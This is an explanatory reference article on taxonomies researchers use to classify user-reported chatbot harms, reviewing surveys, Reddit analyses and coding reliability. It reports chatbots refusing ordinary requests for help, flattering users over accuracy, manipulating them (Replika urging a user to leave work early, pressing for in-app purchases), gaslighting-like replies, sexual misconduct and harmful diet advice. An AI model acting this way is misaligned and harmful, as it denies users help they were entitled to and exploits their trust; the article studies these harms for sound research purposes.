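# How Harmful Chatbot Behaviour Reported by Users Is Classified: Sycophancy, Manipulation, Gaslighting, Human-Likeness and Refusal

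## What a taxonomy of user-reported harm is

A taxonomy of user-reported harm is a set of categories that researchers use to sort users' accounts of how a chatbot hurt them. A chatbot here is any AI system that converses with a user, including general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika, which people use as a friend or partner. The accounts, or user reports, come from survey answers, forum posts and complaints. Users describe the harm in a small set of words, saying that the chatbot flattered, manipulated or gaslit them, acted human, or refused to help. Researchers turn those words into categories so that they can count and compare reports, and so that developers and regulators can decide what to fix first. Both uses depend on how researchers define each category.

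### Behaviour, impact and context

A person struggling with anxiety asked a chatbot for techniques to reduce it. The chatbot refused and recommended a doctor, without fully justifying the refusal or acknowledging the problem, and the person's anxiety got worse. Participant P43 gave this account in a survey of 283 people in the United States with lived experience of mental-health problems, reported in *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024).

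The refusal is a behaviour, meaning something the chatbot did. Chandra and colleagues count content, tone, choice of words and obedience to the user as behaviour. The worsened anxiety is an impact, a negative effect on the person's mental or emotional well-being or on their relations with others. Context is the circumstances that shaped the effect, in this case that P43 was already anxious and had come for help with it. The scheme adapts a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which defines a risk by how bad an event would be and how likely it is. Chandra and colleagues split the "event" into behaviour and context, and added timing because some effects come at once and others build up slowly.

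The same behaviour can affect users differently. The refusal that hurt P43 might not have bothered someone who was only curious about breathing exercises. A researcher also cannot infer the behaviour from the impact alone, because a refusal, an insult or a piece of bad advice can leave a person equally distressed.

A list that puts "sycophancy" beside "dependence" mixes behaviours with impacts, because sycophancy is something a chatbot does and dependence is something that happens to a person. Suppose 30 people report that a chatbot agreed with everything they said until they could no longer decide anything without it, and another 30 report a refusal that upset them. A researcher using this list ticks both "sycophancy" and "dependence" for each person in the first group, but only "refusal" for each person in the second. The tally is 60 harms from sycophancy and 30 from refusal, although the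 groups are the same size, because the list includes dependence but has no entry for being upset.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) sorts 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms into 12 categories, including user frustration. Frustration applies to 45% of the posts, while the next most common category, fabrications and factual errors, applies to 16%. Some of that 45% consists of routine usability complaints. But as Rowe and colleagues point out, people who describe another harm are often frustrated as well, so their posts get both tags. Calling frustration the leading AI harm would therefore rank an impact against the behaviours that cause it. Giving each event one row, with separate fields for behaviour, impact and context, avoids this problem and lets researchers see which behaviours go with which impacts.

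### Five working definitions

The five categories that this reference takes apart need at least a provisional meaning:

- *Sycophancy* is agreement with or flattery of the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism.
- *Manipulation* is influence on a person's beliefs or actions that bypasses or exploits their judgement, where persuasion would offer reasons.
- *Gaslighting* is conduct that leads a person to doubt their own perception, memory or sanity.
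- *Anthropomorphism*, or human-likeness, is either a chatbot's human-like presentation or a user's perception of it as human-like.
- *Denial of service* is a chatbot's refusal or failure to answer a request or acknowledge a problem, and has nothing to do with the computer attack of the same name.

Researchers disagree about all five categories. For manipulation and gaslighting, they disagree largely about intent, because people ordinarily use both words to accuse somebody of trying to do something, and it is unclear what trying would mean for a chatbot. Gaslighting is also defined partly by its effect, so nobody can identify a case from the chatbot's words alone. Sycophancy presupposes a standard of accuracy or usefulness, which is hard to set when a user wants comfort. Anthropomorphism covers both what the system does and what the person sees in it. A refusal can be the right response and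 still hurt the user.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Impact and context in the person's own words, with the same questions put to everyone | How common a harm is, if researchers recruit only people who suffered one; the chatbot's exact words |
| Forum post | Harms that no researcher thought to ask about, soon after they occur | Who the writer is; whether events went as told; the experience of people who do not post |
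| Complaint | What a person found serious enough to take to a company or an authority | Harms that people do not notice or do not blame on the product |
| Full chat log | The exact words on both sides, in order | What the person felt, what they did afterwards, and any context they never typed |
| Expert list | Harms that have not happened yet, or that no individual could notice | Whether a harm occurs, how often, and how badly |

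P43's case shows how chat logs and survey answers complement each other. A chat log would show whether the chatbot explained its refusal, but it would probably end there, without recording that P43's anxiety got worse. The survey answer records the anxiety but relies on P43's memory for the wording of the refusal. Chandra and colleagues tried to get both by inviting, but not requiring, participants to upload screenshots or a link to the conversation.

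Their survey cannot show how common such harm is among users in general, because only people who had already suffered a negative psychological impact from a chatbot could take part. About half of the accounts described interference with daily activities, but this is a proportion of harmful episodes.

The main advantage of forum posts is that people write them without a researcher's prompting. Rowe and colleagues argue that posts also reveal harms that product logs and complaints may miss, such as harm to people who never used the system and fears about what a company does with personal data. They acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, that platforms increasingly carry machine-written text, and that what people post may not match what they think or do. They therefore treat the posts as partial and noisy traces of harm.

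### Bottom-up and top-down taxonomies

Researchers build a bottom-up taxonomy by reading the reports and merging recurring themes into categories. In a top-down taxonomy, experts set the categories from theory and published literature before anyone sorts a report.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) presents one of the best-known top-down lists. The team, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, drew on research in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics and other fields, civil-society analyses, news reports and their own expertise. They identified 21 risks in six areas, and in 2022 published a conference paper on the taxonomy. They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated" and illustrated it with a fictitious dialogue, so the list can include risks that nobody has yet reported.

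Three of the 21 risks fall under human-computer interaction and concern chatbots directly. First, people may overestimate a human-like system's abilities and rely on it unsafely. Second, conversation may create new ways to exploit people's trust, nudge them or manipulate them. Third, a system that presents itself as a female assistant, for example, may reinforce stereotypes. The list includes human-likeness and manipulation but has no headings for sycophancy, gaslighting or refusal. The team finished in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and said that some risks would only become apparent over time.

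Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected and classified risks from existing frameworks. Their project, usually known as the MIT AI Risk Repository, now holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. To build its list of domains, they tried to sort the extracted risks into the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger's team and revised that taxonomy until the risks fitted. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and they could place 87% of the risks in it. A second classification records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after release.

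One of their aims was to clear up confusion over names, where one word covers different risks and different words cover the same one. The confusion persists with "manipulation". Manipulation of people appears in the descriptions of five subdomains, which cover influence campaigns, fraud, misplaced trust in AI, systems that pursue their own goals, and dangerous capabilities. A user who writes "it manipulated me" gives little indication of which one applies. The subdomain "Overreliance and unsafe use" has the opposite problem because it combines anthropomorphising, trust and emotional dependence. It includes both people who find a chatbot eerily human but do not depend on it and people who cannot stop consulting what they regard as a machine.

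Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit categories with the 24 MIT subdomains and judged that the categories fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and omitted 3. The omitted subdomains are concentration of power, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, which people can seldom trace to a particular product in their own lives. Reddit users also described grief at losing an AI companion that a company had altered or withdrawn, a harm with no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy that Rowe and colleagues reviewed.

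The figure of 13 deserves some caution because a broad heading can count as covered when only part of it is matched. The researchers counted "Overreliance and unsafe use" as covered based on two Reddit categories, one for addiction and dependency and one for severe mental-health crises. Neither category mentions human-likeness, which is half of the MIT subdomain's description.

Few taxonomies are purely one kind or the other. Weidinger's team drew on news reports of actual incidents. Chandra and colleagues built their categories from survey answers, but the survey included a checklist with labels such as "sycophancy" and "gaslighting", so participants saw some of the experts' terms before they had finished answering.

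### Coding and agreement between coders

Coding means assigning reports to categories by written rules, which researchers collect in a codebook. The rules leave room for judgement, so coders can disagree. One coder might label P43's account "denial of service" because the chatbot declined the request, while another might count "see a doctor" as an answer and choose "emotional insensitivity". Inter-rater agreement measures how often coders who work independently give the same label.

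The simplest measure is the percentage of reports on which two coders agree, and for rare categories it misleads badly. Take an invented set of 100 reports, in which coders A and B each decide whether a report describes gaslighting:

| | B: gaslighting | B: not gaslighting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gaslighting | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A: not gaslighting | 3 | 93 | 96 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 94 out of 100 reports, but nearly all of that agreement is on reports that plainly have nothing to do with gaslighting. Of the seven reports that at least one coder marked as gaslighting, only one was marked by both. Two people who each assigned four "gaslighting" labels at random would have agreed almost as often across the 100 reports.

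Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that the coders could have achieved beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Each coder uses the label "gaslighting" in 4% of cases, so by chance both would use it in 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of cases, and neither would use it in 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216. Chance agreement is therefore 0.0016 + 0.9216 = 0.9232. With observed agreement of 0.94, kappa is (0.94 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) = 0.0168 / 0.0768, or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

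When the category is common, the same observed agreement gives a higher kappa. If both coders mark the same 47 reports, neither marks another 47, and each coder alone marks three of the remaining six, observed agreement is again 94%. Chance agreement falls to 0.50, so kappa rises to 0.88.

Rowe and colleagues ran into this when they checked the output of the language model that processed their posts. Two researchers judged whether each of 100 machine-written summaries included the main harm in the original post. They agreed on 93% of the summaries, with a kappa of 0.19. They also judged 14 of the model's labels for who had been harmed, and agreed on 85.7% of them, with a kappa of zero. Kappa is zero when one coder gives the same verdict every time, because chance agreement then equals observed agreement and the numerator is zero.

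They attribute such values to the lopsided data and also report Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, which stays high when one label dominates (0.92 for the summaries). This defence is fair when the question is whether most summaries are good, but it is much weaker for a rare harm. In the invented gaslighting table, AC1 is about 0.94 even though the coders agree on only one case of gaslighting out of seven. For a rare category, the number of cases that both coders marked is more informative than any single coefficient.

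Some taxonomies have no agreement coefficient. Chandra and colleagues discussed their categories until the co-authors reached a consensus, which gives no estimate of whether other people would sort the same reports the same way. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people outside the team can apply their categories reliably, and that extracting and coding the risks in duplicate would have reduced the chance of error. Even a kappa of 1 would show only that coders sorted the reports the same way, since two coders can agree perfectly about the text of P43's account without knowing what the chatbot wrote.

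## From a checklist of labels to nineteen behaviours

Chandra and colleagues gave their survey participants all five labels as boxes to tick, then sorted the responses into 19 behaviours. They kept only "denial of service" as a category name in their final taxonomy and merged, renamed or redefined the other labels.

### The survey

The survey ran from July to September 2024. Participants had to be at least 18, understand English and have been harmed by a chatbot. The researchers sought out people with lived experience of mental-health problems as "extreme users" who could tell them about psychological risks. About 96% of participants came through UserTesting, a platform that collects public feedback on products, and were paid about $10. The team stopped recruiting early on a second paid platform because of quality problems, and only about 1% of participants came through social media.

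The 283 participants described 297 episodes. The researchers dropped seven that were incomprehensible or involved no negative experience, which left 290 episodes from 279 people, about three quarters of them aged 18 to 35. ChatGPT accounts for 204 of the episodes (70.3%), and the companion apps Character.AI and Replika together account for 24. The survey therefore has relatively little material on companion apps, where one would expect human-likeness to matter most. Participants could give more than one purpose for using the chatbot, and the most common were getting advice (55.9%) and doing research (39.7%).

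Participants recalled the last time a chatbot had affected them badly. They wrote about the context, what the chatbot did, how it hurt them and how long the effect lasted, and only then saw the checklist. This order is a strength of the design because the labels could not influence participants' first descriptions. The definitions printed beside the questions may still have influenced them, since the one for impact mentioned anxiety, depression, reduced self-esteem and isolation.

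### The checklist

The checklist had 15 named behaviours and an "other" box, and participants could tick as many as applied. Each label came with a sentence that began "The AI conversational agent". The sentence continued "was overly agreeable" for sycophancy, "appeared / behaved / sounded similar to a human" for anthropomorphism, and "denied providing any answer or serve my request" for denial of service. It ended "tried gaslighting me" for gaslighting and "tried manipulating/persuading my thoughts/actions" for the single box that covered manipulation and targeted persuasion.

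The gaslighting sentence repeats the word instead of defining it, so someone who uses "gaslighting" for any flat contradiction could tick the box, as could someone who had begun to doubt their own memory. The manipulation box is also too broad, because people could tick it whether the chatbot tricked them or persuaded them with good reasons.

Both sentences also contain the word "tried", so participants had to guess at intent. A later question was whether the chatbot's developer had intended the behaviour, and participants could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no". Chandra and colleagues did not publish the answers, which would have helped to interpret the ticks for manipulation and gaslighting.

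Even a long checklist can miss a user's main complaint. Participant P218 wanted legal guidance, but the chatbot kept turning the conversation to the emotional state of P218's spouse. The researchers' summary describes the chatbot as excessively agreeable, clichéd and overly positive, which corresponds to three boxes on the checklist (sycophancy, lack of novelty and excessive positivity). But P218's main complaint was that the chatbot hadn't answered the legal question.

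### From responses to categories

Two of the researchers began by open-coding about a quarter of the responses (roughly 70 episodes), writing labels to fit the text instead of choosing them from a list. This produced a first set of behaviours, impacts and contexts. Four researchers then divided the categories among themselves. Each defined, merged and split their share and looked for examples that would test the boundaries, using reflexive thematic analysis, which relies on the researcher's interpretation of recurring themes. Finally, all the co-authors held a consensus discussion.

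Because the work was divided this way, the classification is most likely to be weak at the borders between categories. Different people may have defined "denial of service" and "emotional insensitivity", and P43's account would fit either category.

The team also discussed its lists in three one-hour online workshops between August and October 2024. The seven participants belonged to an advisory board on technology and mental health, and all had lived experience. They commented on the lists in the first session and on a revised taxonomy in the second. Chandra and colleagues do not say which categories changed, so readers cannot tell how much the workshops contributed.

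The 19 behaviours fall into four groups:

- *Harmful or inappropriate content:* harmful suggestions; inappropriate content; irrelevant, insufficient or incomplete information; misinformation; biased information; erasure; stereotyping or demeaning content.
- *Manipulation and psychological control tactics:* persuasive behaviour; over-accommodation; over-confidence.
- *Violation of trust and safety:* inconsistent information or behaviour; denial of service; access to private, sensitive or confidential information.
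- *Inappropriate content delivery:* disrespect; emotional insensitivity; excessive negativity; excessive positivity; machine-like responses; human-like responses.

The checklist had no label for several of the nineteen behaviours, including over-confidence, erasure, emotional insensitivity and harmful suggestions. These omissions are the best argument for letting people describe an episode before offering them labels. Conversely, "Lying/Deception" was on the checklist but has no class of its own in the final list. A false statement would now probably count as misinformation, which a coder can identify without deciding whether the chatbot meant to deceive.

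The 12 impacts on the checklist became 21 classes, ranging from over-reliance and loss of trust to existential crisis and the worsening of a mental illness. The 15 contexts cover the person's background, their psychological state and the circumstances of use. Income is one of them, because participant P230 could not afford the professional therapy the chatbot suggested.

### What became of the five labels

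Chandra and colleagues did not publish a mapping from the checklist to the final classes, but an appendix gives gaslighting as an example of "persuasive behaviour". Denial of service has the same name in both. The other three matches below are inferences from the wording.

| Checklist label | Nearest final class | What changed | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Over-accommodation | Adds flattery, and a frequent cost to accuracy, useful feedback or critical analysis | Inferred: both describe excessive agreement |
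| Manipulation / targeted persuasion | Persuasive behaviour | Adds that the user comes to doubt their perceptions, memory or reality | Inferred: both mention influence on thoughts and actions |
| Gaslighting | Persuasive behaviour | Replaces the bare word with a description | The researchers' own example |
| Anthropomorphism | Human-like response | Drops "appeared" and "sounded"; machine-like response becomes a harm as well | Inferred: both describe likeness to a human |
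| Denial of service | Denial of service | Adds failure to answer and failure to acknowledge the user's problem | Same name |

Describing sycophancy as "overly agreeable" leaves each participant to decide how much agreement is too much. The definition of over-accommodation is more helpful because it specifies what the user loses when a chatbot puts approval first. But the loss only has to occur "often", so a coder could still count harmless flattery as over-accommodation.

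The researchers' example of over-accommodation is strange. Participant P194's chatbot gave inaccurate answers, apologised repeatedly and offered entirely different responses to the same question. Another coder could reasonably have put this under "inconsistent information or behaviour", which belongs to a different group. If someone adds up the groups, a chatbot that gives way too easily would count towards the total for manipulation, because over-accommodation is classed as a manipulation and control tactic.

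The definition of persuasive behaviour has two parts. The chatbot asserts its own narrative over the user's, so that the user doubts their perceptions, memory or reality, and it tries to influence what the user thinks and does. The first part is close to the ordinary meaning of gaslighting, and the second resembles the manipulation box.

Because the definition of "persuasive behaviour" joins its two parts with "and", it excludes some behaviour that many people would call manipulation. If a companion app pleads with a lonely user not to log off, the user doesn't doubt their memory or senses, so a coder applying the definition strictly could not use this label. The group heading includes the word "manipulation", but the only other behaviours in the group are over-accommodation and over-confidence, and neither fits.

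The name "persuasive behaviour" is also misleading, because a regulator who searched the final list for gaslighting would not find it and might well skip over this category as harmless. The researchers' example, however, involves clear harm. Participant P141 heard noises at home, and the chatbot suggested a link to their past schizophrenia. P141 felt unable to trust their own senses, even though a doctor had told them their case was mild.

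The checklist sentence for anthropomorphism mixed what the chatbot did with how it came across. The final class covers human-like characteristics, behaviours or responses exhibited by the chatbot, which shifts the emphasis to its conduct. However, the example still illustrates human-likeness partly through the user's reaction. Participant P153 felt as if they were talking to a friend, was uneasy afterwards and grew emotionally attached to the chatbot.

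Machine-like response covers superficial, generic and impersonal replies. Participant P231 asked ChatGPT for ways to reduce anxiety and found it too "robotic" to help much. Chandra and colleagues associate complaints about human-likeness with companionship, and those about machine-likeness with advice on personal struggles or well-being. Not all their examples fit this pattern. Participant P54 wanted company but got generic answers, which reminded them how little real companionship they had. Making every chatbot less human-like, which would have helped P153, would have made P54's experience worse.

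On the checklist, **denial of service** meant withholding an answer or not serving a request. The final class also includes failing to acknowledge the person's problem, which a chatbot can do even while answering the question well. The researchers put at least one refusal under "erasure" instead.

The class also shows how a summary can omit a detail that affects how a refusal is judged. According to the main text, participant P43 asked about techniques to reduce anxiety. In a quote in an appendix, P43 complains that the chatbot "wouldn't even answer a simple question about my meds". Both may be accurate, since a conversation can contain several questions. But a chatbot has a better reason to recommend a doctor when the question is about medication, so a coder who saw only the summary would probably judge the refusal more harshly.

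### Severity and duration

Participants rated each episode's effect on their daily life using five options. They chose "no noticeable impact" for 15 episodes and "barely noticeable" for 126. Another 130 episodes interfered with daily activity and 18 interfered significantly. In one episode, the person could not carry out daily activities at all.

The top two options on the impact scale account for 19 of the 290 episodes, or 6.6%, which is a small minority but still a serious finding for a group that mostly used general-purpose chatbots. Chandra and colleagues write that more than half of the responses reported a severe impact that interfered with daily activity, but "severe" is too strong, because they reach more than half only by including the middle option.

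The effects usually came at once (83.1%) and often passed quickly. In 139 episodes (47.9%), there was no lasting effect or the effect ended within a week. In 71 (24.5%), it lasted more than a month, and in 22 of those it lasted more than six months. These durations may be too short, because a person who answers two weeks after an episode cannot report an effect of three months. The survey included a question about how long ago the episode took place, but the published statistics do not include the answers.

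Asking about "the last time" something happened also suits some harms better than others. People can say when a chatbot insulted them, but they may never be able to say when they began to depend on it. The high share of immediate effects could therefore be due as much to the question as to the chatbots. Chandra and colleagues warn that over-reliance or attachment may gradually lead to friction with other people.

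The most important omission is how many participants ticked each label and how many accounts Chandra and colleagues placed in each final class. They write that participants "frequently" reported persuasive behaviour and emotional insensitivity, which could mean 30 accounts or 100. They also do not break down severity by behaviour, so a developer cannot learn from the survey whether refusals did more damage than flattery.

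They argue against relying on simple tallies because developers tend to put off risks that look minor, and because frequency is a simplistic proxy for how much a behaviour matters. This is a fair point about priorities, but the counts would also have shown how well the labels work. The "gaslighting" label would be a usable shortcut in future surveys if most of the people who ticked it had written about doubting their memory, but not if most had written about a chatbot that refused to admit a mistake.

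### Four composite stories

Chandra and colleagues wrote four short stories, or vignettes, to show how context changes the effect of a behaviour. They combined details from several survey responses and state that the stories are fictional and do not represent any individual.

The examples of John and Leah show how the same chatbot behaviour can affect users differently. John, who has ADHD, has argued with his sister and asks a chatbot how to cool off. It advises him to express his anger more directly, without worrying too much about the consequences. He dismisses the advice but decides to be more careful with chatbots. Leah, who has long struggled with stress and her body image, asks how to take back control of her life. The chatbot suggests restricting her diet or exercising intensely for a few hours, and she ends the evening lonelier and more desperate. The researchers classify both replies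 as harmful suggestions, but they label the impact on John "erosion of trust" and the impact on Leah "physiological harm".

They attribute the difference to context, but the two chatbots also gave different advice. Telling someone with body-image problems to restrict their diet is more dangerous than telling someone to vent at a sibling. A fair test of context would give John and Leah the same reply. The impact labels are debatable too. Trusting a chatbot less after it gives bad advice is a sensible reaction, and Leah never follows the advice in the story. Participant P79 did follow a chatbot's advice to restrict their eating and self-harmed as a result, which is a much clearer case of physiological harm.

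Jane and Raj show how two different behaviours can have the same impact. Jane is recovering from alcohol dependence and asks for ways to manage her cravings at night. The chatbot tells her to contact a hotline or a professional, and repeats this when she rephrases the question. She feels like just another case. Raj, who has schizophrenia, hears noises and asks whether he is imagining them. The chatbot replies that his mind can play tricks on him and that it is probably nothing, then asks whether he left a window open. He starts to doubt his senses. The researchers classify Jane's episode as denial of service and Raj's as persuasive behaviour. They assign both the impact "loss of individuality", a sense that the chatbot does not recognise or value what is particular to the person.

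Jane's story has a close parallel in the survey. While in withdrawal at night, participant P36 wanted help with alcohol abuse, and the chatbot sent them to a suicide hotline. Raj's story is harder to assess as an example of gaslighting, because he asked whether the noises were imaginary and the chatbot answered him. Telling him they were real could have been worse.

For the last workshop the researchers merged the four stories into a branching one about Alex, a 30-year-old man with anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. In one branch the chatbot suggests that he talk to a loved one, which reminds him of trauma involving his parents. In another it recommends a therapist he cannot afford. Participants placed coloured notes at the turning points to mark what a chatbot should never do, what it could do differently and what Alex could do differently. They wanted chatbots to acknowledge feelings,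 ask questions before proposing solutions and be clear about their limits. They also advised chatbots to disengage in some situations, which is hard to reconcile with treating denial of service as a harm.

The stories work well for this purpose because a design team needs plausible cases to argue over. But they are weak evidence that context changes the impact, because the researchers decided how each story would end.

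Context also affects what a chatbot writes. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes an audit in which simulated users with different psychological vulnerabilities talked to chatbots, and an automated judge scored how concerning the replies were. The scores depended on the combination of a user's vulnerability and their intent, such as seeking emotional reliance on the chatbot or help with a risky action. Conversations with simulated users who had no vulnerability scored lower. If chatbots respond to real people in the same way, a person like Leah may receive worse replies than John and also be more easily hurt by them. The audit measures only the chatbots' behaviour, because simulated users cannot be hurt.

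*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) applies a similar idea on a much larger scale. The researchers took patterns of harmful behaviour from documented cases, including suicides and psychotic episodes, and generated 2,160 scenarios with different users and circumstances. They ran each scenario on four language models. The scenarios are based on real cases, but the users are again simulated.

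### Limitations and later taxonomies

Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that seven workshop participants are too few to show that the taxonomy applies generally. They based the vignettes on people with existing mental-health conditions, and people without them might see the same episodes differently. They also studied only psychological effects, not physical or financial harm, although "physiological harm" is one of their impact classes.

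Two later projects linked to the original study drew up new lists with narrower categories rather than sorting new reports into the 19 classes. The obvious next step would be for an outside team to do that sorting.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) work at Microsoft, as did several of Chandra's co-authors. Their paper, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, also distinguishes behaviour, impact and user context, but it measures only behaviour, on the grounds that a company cannot see the harm in its data. It covers eight behaviours that a coder can recognise in a single reply. Four are kinds of human-likeness: claiming to have consciousness, a human life history, a body or emotions. The closest to sycophancy is promising to agree with the user unconditionally. None of the eight covers gaslighting or refusal.

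Narrow definitions make it possible to check the coding. A language model's labels matched a human annotator's 92.4% of the time overall, and between 83.1% and 98.9% of the time for individual behaviours. Every detector that Akpinar and colleagues tested did comparatively badly on claims of emotion. The best reached an F1 score of 0.576, where 1 means finding every case with no false alarms. A class as broad as "human-like response" is likely to be harder to classify than a claim such as "I feel sad about that".

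*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies emotional overreliance as something users do, such as deferring to a companion chatbot on important judgements, and records harm in a separate field. The survey study, by contrast, classifies over-reliance as an impact. Munmun De Choudhury co-wrote the survey study and was one of the two supervisors of the newer project. The team applied the new scheme to 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They found behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and visible harm to the person or their relationships in 10.5%. Counting every sign of reliance as an impact would therefore have made harm appear about six times as common. Some of the gap may be harm that never appeared in the transcripts.

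## Taxonomies built from forum posts and complaints

The survey asked people to recall a harmful episode. Three other projects used existing posts on Reddit, a website of topic forums called subreddits. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed screenshots of conversations with Replika. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) looked at discussions of seven general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Rowe and colleagues covered AI harms of every kind. Each team used a language model to label most of its material because there was far too much for people to read.

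### Collecting the posts

Zhang and colleagues downloaded six years of public posts from r/replika, the largest online forum for Replika users. The posts contained 40,243 images, mostly screenshots. The team used software to extract the text and identify the speakers by position, since Replika's messages appear on the left and the user's on the right. Removing 4,853 images without usable text left 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users, each excerpt paired with the post it came from.

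Screenshots preserve the chatbot's exact words, but users chose what to capture, and a few exchanges may leave out what led up to them. Some forum members also tried to provoke Replika. In one popular challenge, they handed it a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do.

The counts also describe early versions of one app, because the collection ends on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Even during the collection period, Replika's maker changed the app by shutting down erotic role-play in early 2023, after users complained of unwanted sexual advances. It restored the feature for some users a month later.

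Li and colleagues searched 51 subreddits for posts made between ChatGPT's release and 1 June 2025 that named any of the seven chatbots they studied. The subreddits ranged from forums about a single chatbot to general ones about jokes and films. They collected only top-ranking posts and the comments on them, which favours complaints that other users found interesting. After filtering, 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments remained.

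Rowe and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They labelled posts from 90 hand-picked subreddits and used them to refine instructions for Google's language model Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. They then ran the model on a sample from all active subreddits and selected the 1,000 with the highest share of posts about AI harm. From those they took 5.7 million posts from between January 2025 and June 2026, of which the model kept about 575,000. The team left out comments and posts of fewer than 50 words. Running the model, including for the later sorting, cost about $3,500, so another team could afford to repeat it.

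### How many posts the filter got wrong

Two researchers checked the model's filtering on 100 posts, 50 that it had kept and 50 that it had rejected. Of the kept posts, 35 described an AI harm, a precision of 0.70. One of the rejected posts also described an AI harm, so the model had caught 35 of the 36 real cases in the sample, which Rowe and colleagues report as a recall of 0.97.

That recall figure is too high because the model rejected about nine posts for every one it kept, but the sample has equal numbers of both. Each rejected post in the check represents about 104,000 posts in the full collection, while each kept post represents about 11,500. The totals and ranges below are calculated from the published check and do not appear in the paper.

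| | Checked | Wrong | Estimated errors in the full collection | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the model kept | 50 | 15 | 172,000 wrongly kept | 103,000 to 256,000 |
| Posts the model rejected | 50 | 1 | 104,000 missed | 3,000 to 550,000 |

On the central estimates, the model kept about 402,000 real harm posts and missed 104,000. Its recall on the full collection would then be

$$\frac{402{,}000}{402{,}000 + 104{,}000} \approx 0.80$$

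The estimated number of missed posts has a very wide range because it depends on a single post. Checking a few hundred more rejected posts would narrow the range with little extra work.

Rowe and colleagues accepted false alarms to miss fewer harms, and expected the later sorting to remove the false alarms. But only 21,629 posts ended up under "Other", and even the low estimate of wrongly kept posts is 103,000, so most of the wrongly kept posts probably carry a harm label. In a separate check of 60 sorted posts, two researchers found at least one correct label on every post. Both results can hold if a label can fit a post that does not describe an AI harm. For example, "Service outages" could be an accurate label for a routine complaint about a website.

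### Choosing the categories

Zhang and colleagues began with a codebook drawn from existing AI harm taxonomies. Two researchers tried it on 400 excerpts and found that it focused on outcomes such as financial loss and had no category for behaviours such as infidelity. They rewrote it around behaviours and borrowed categories from research on human relationships. The final version has 13 behaviours in six groups and combines expert categories with what the researchers found in the screenshots.

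The researchers coded 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, coded the other 33,390. The researchers found harmful behaviour in 454 excerpts, or 22.7%. The share for the whole collection is 29.3%, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o seems to have applied the harm labels more freely than the researchers did. At the researchers' rate, the collection would contain about 8,000 harmful excerpts instead of the reported 10,371.

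Li and colleagues took their main categories from the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose definition of risk Chandra and colleagues had adapted. The framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability, safety, fairness, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, and protection of privacy. A language model read each post or comment and extracted the chatbot's name, the NIST category, a short description of the risk and a supporting quotation. Software then grouped the descriptions by similarity of meaning, and two researchers named the groups, which form the lower level of the taxonomy.

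Rowe and colleagues left even the naming to a language model and kept existing taxonomies out of its instructions. The process had four steps:

1. The model summarised each post and extracted about five short concepts from the summary.
2. It merged the concepts in batches of 200, and a second round of merging left about 43,000.
3. It received the 20,000 concepts that occurred in the most posts, in a single prompt, and arranged them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
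4. It went back to the full posts and gave each one every heading that described a core part of the text.

The instructions for the third step required two to eight subcategories per category. This limit forces thousands of concepts into a few dozen headings, and a different model or prompt might have led to different groupings. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how a team of human analysts would have divided the same posts.

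### What the counts show

The Replika counts are shares of the excerpts that contained harmful behaviour:

| Group | Share | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct 16.3%, antisocial behaviour 10%, physical aggression 8% |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard 13.2%, control 6.2%, manipulation 3.5%, infidelity 3% |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 18.7% | No subdivision |
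| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Verbal abuse 6.4%, biased opinion 3% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Substance abuse 4.5%, self-harm and suicide 2.9% |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | No subdivision |

Manipulation accounts for 365 excerpts, or 3.5% of the harmful ones and about 1% of the whole collection. The category includes gaslighting, emotional blackmail, deception and pressure to buy things in the app. In the published example, Replika asks for a necklace after the user has said they don't have enough coins for one.

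The low figure depends heavily on how Zhang and colleagues define manipulation. They define it as subtle and put overt pressure under "control". When a user asked whether to leave work early, Replika said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it. That counts as control, though many people would call it manipulative. Manipulation and control together make up 9.7% of the harmful excerpts. The counts also add up to the total, so each excerpt seems to have only one label. If Replika used guilt to pressure someone into a sexual scene, the excerpt could count as sexual misconduct and not as manipulation.

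Not every excerpt reports harm. Zhang and colleagues included cases where the user complained or reacted with sadness, anger or fear, but also cases where the chatbot's behaviour could have bad consequences. In their example of substance abuse, Replika offers the user spaghetti and cannabis for a date night, and the user happily accepts.

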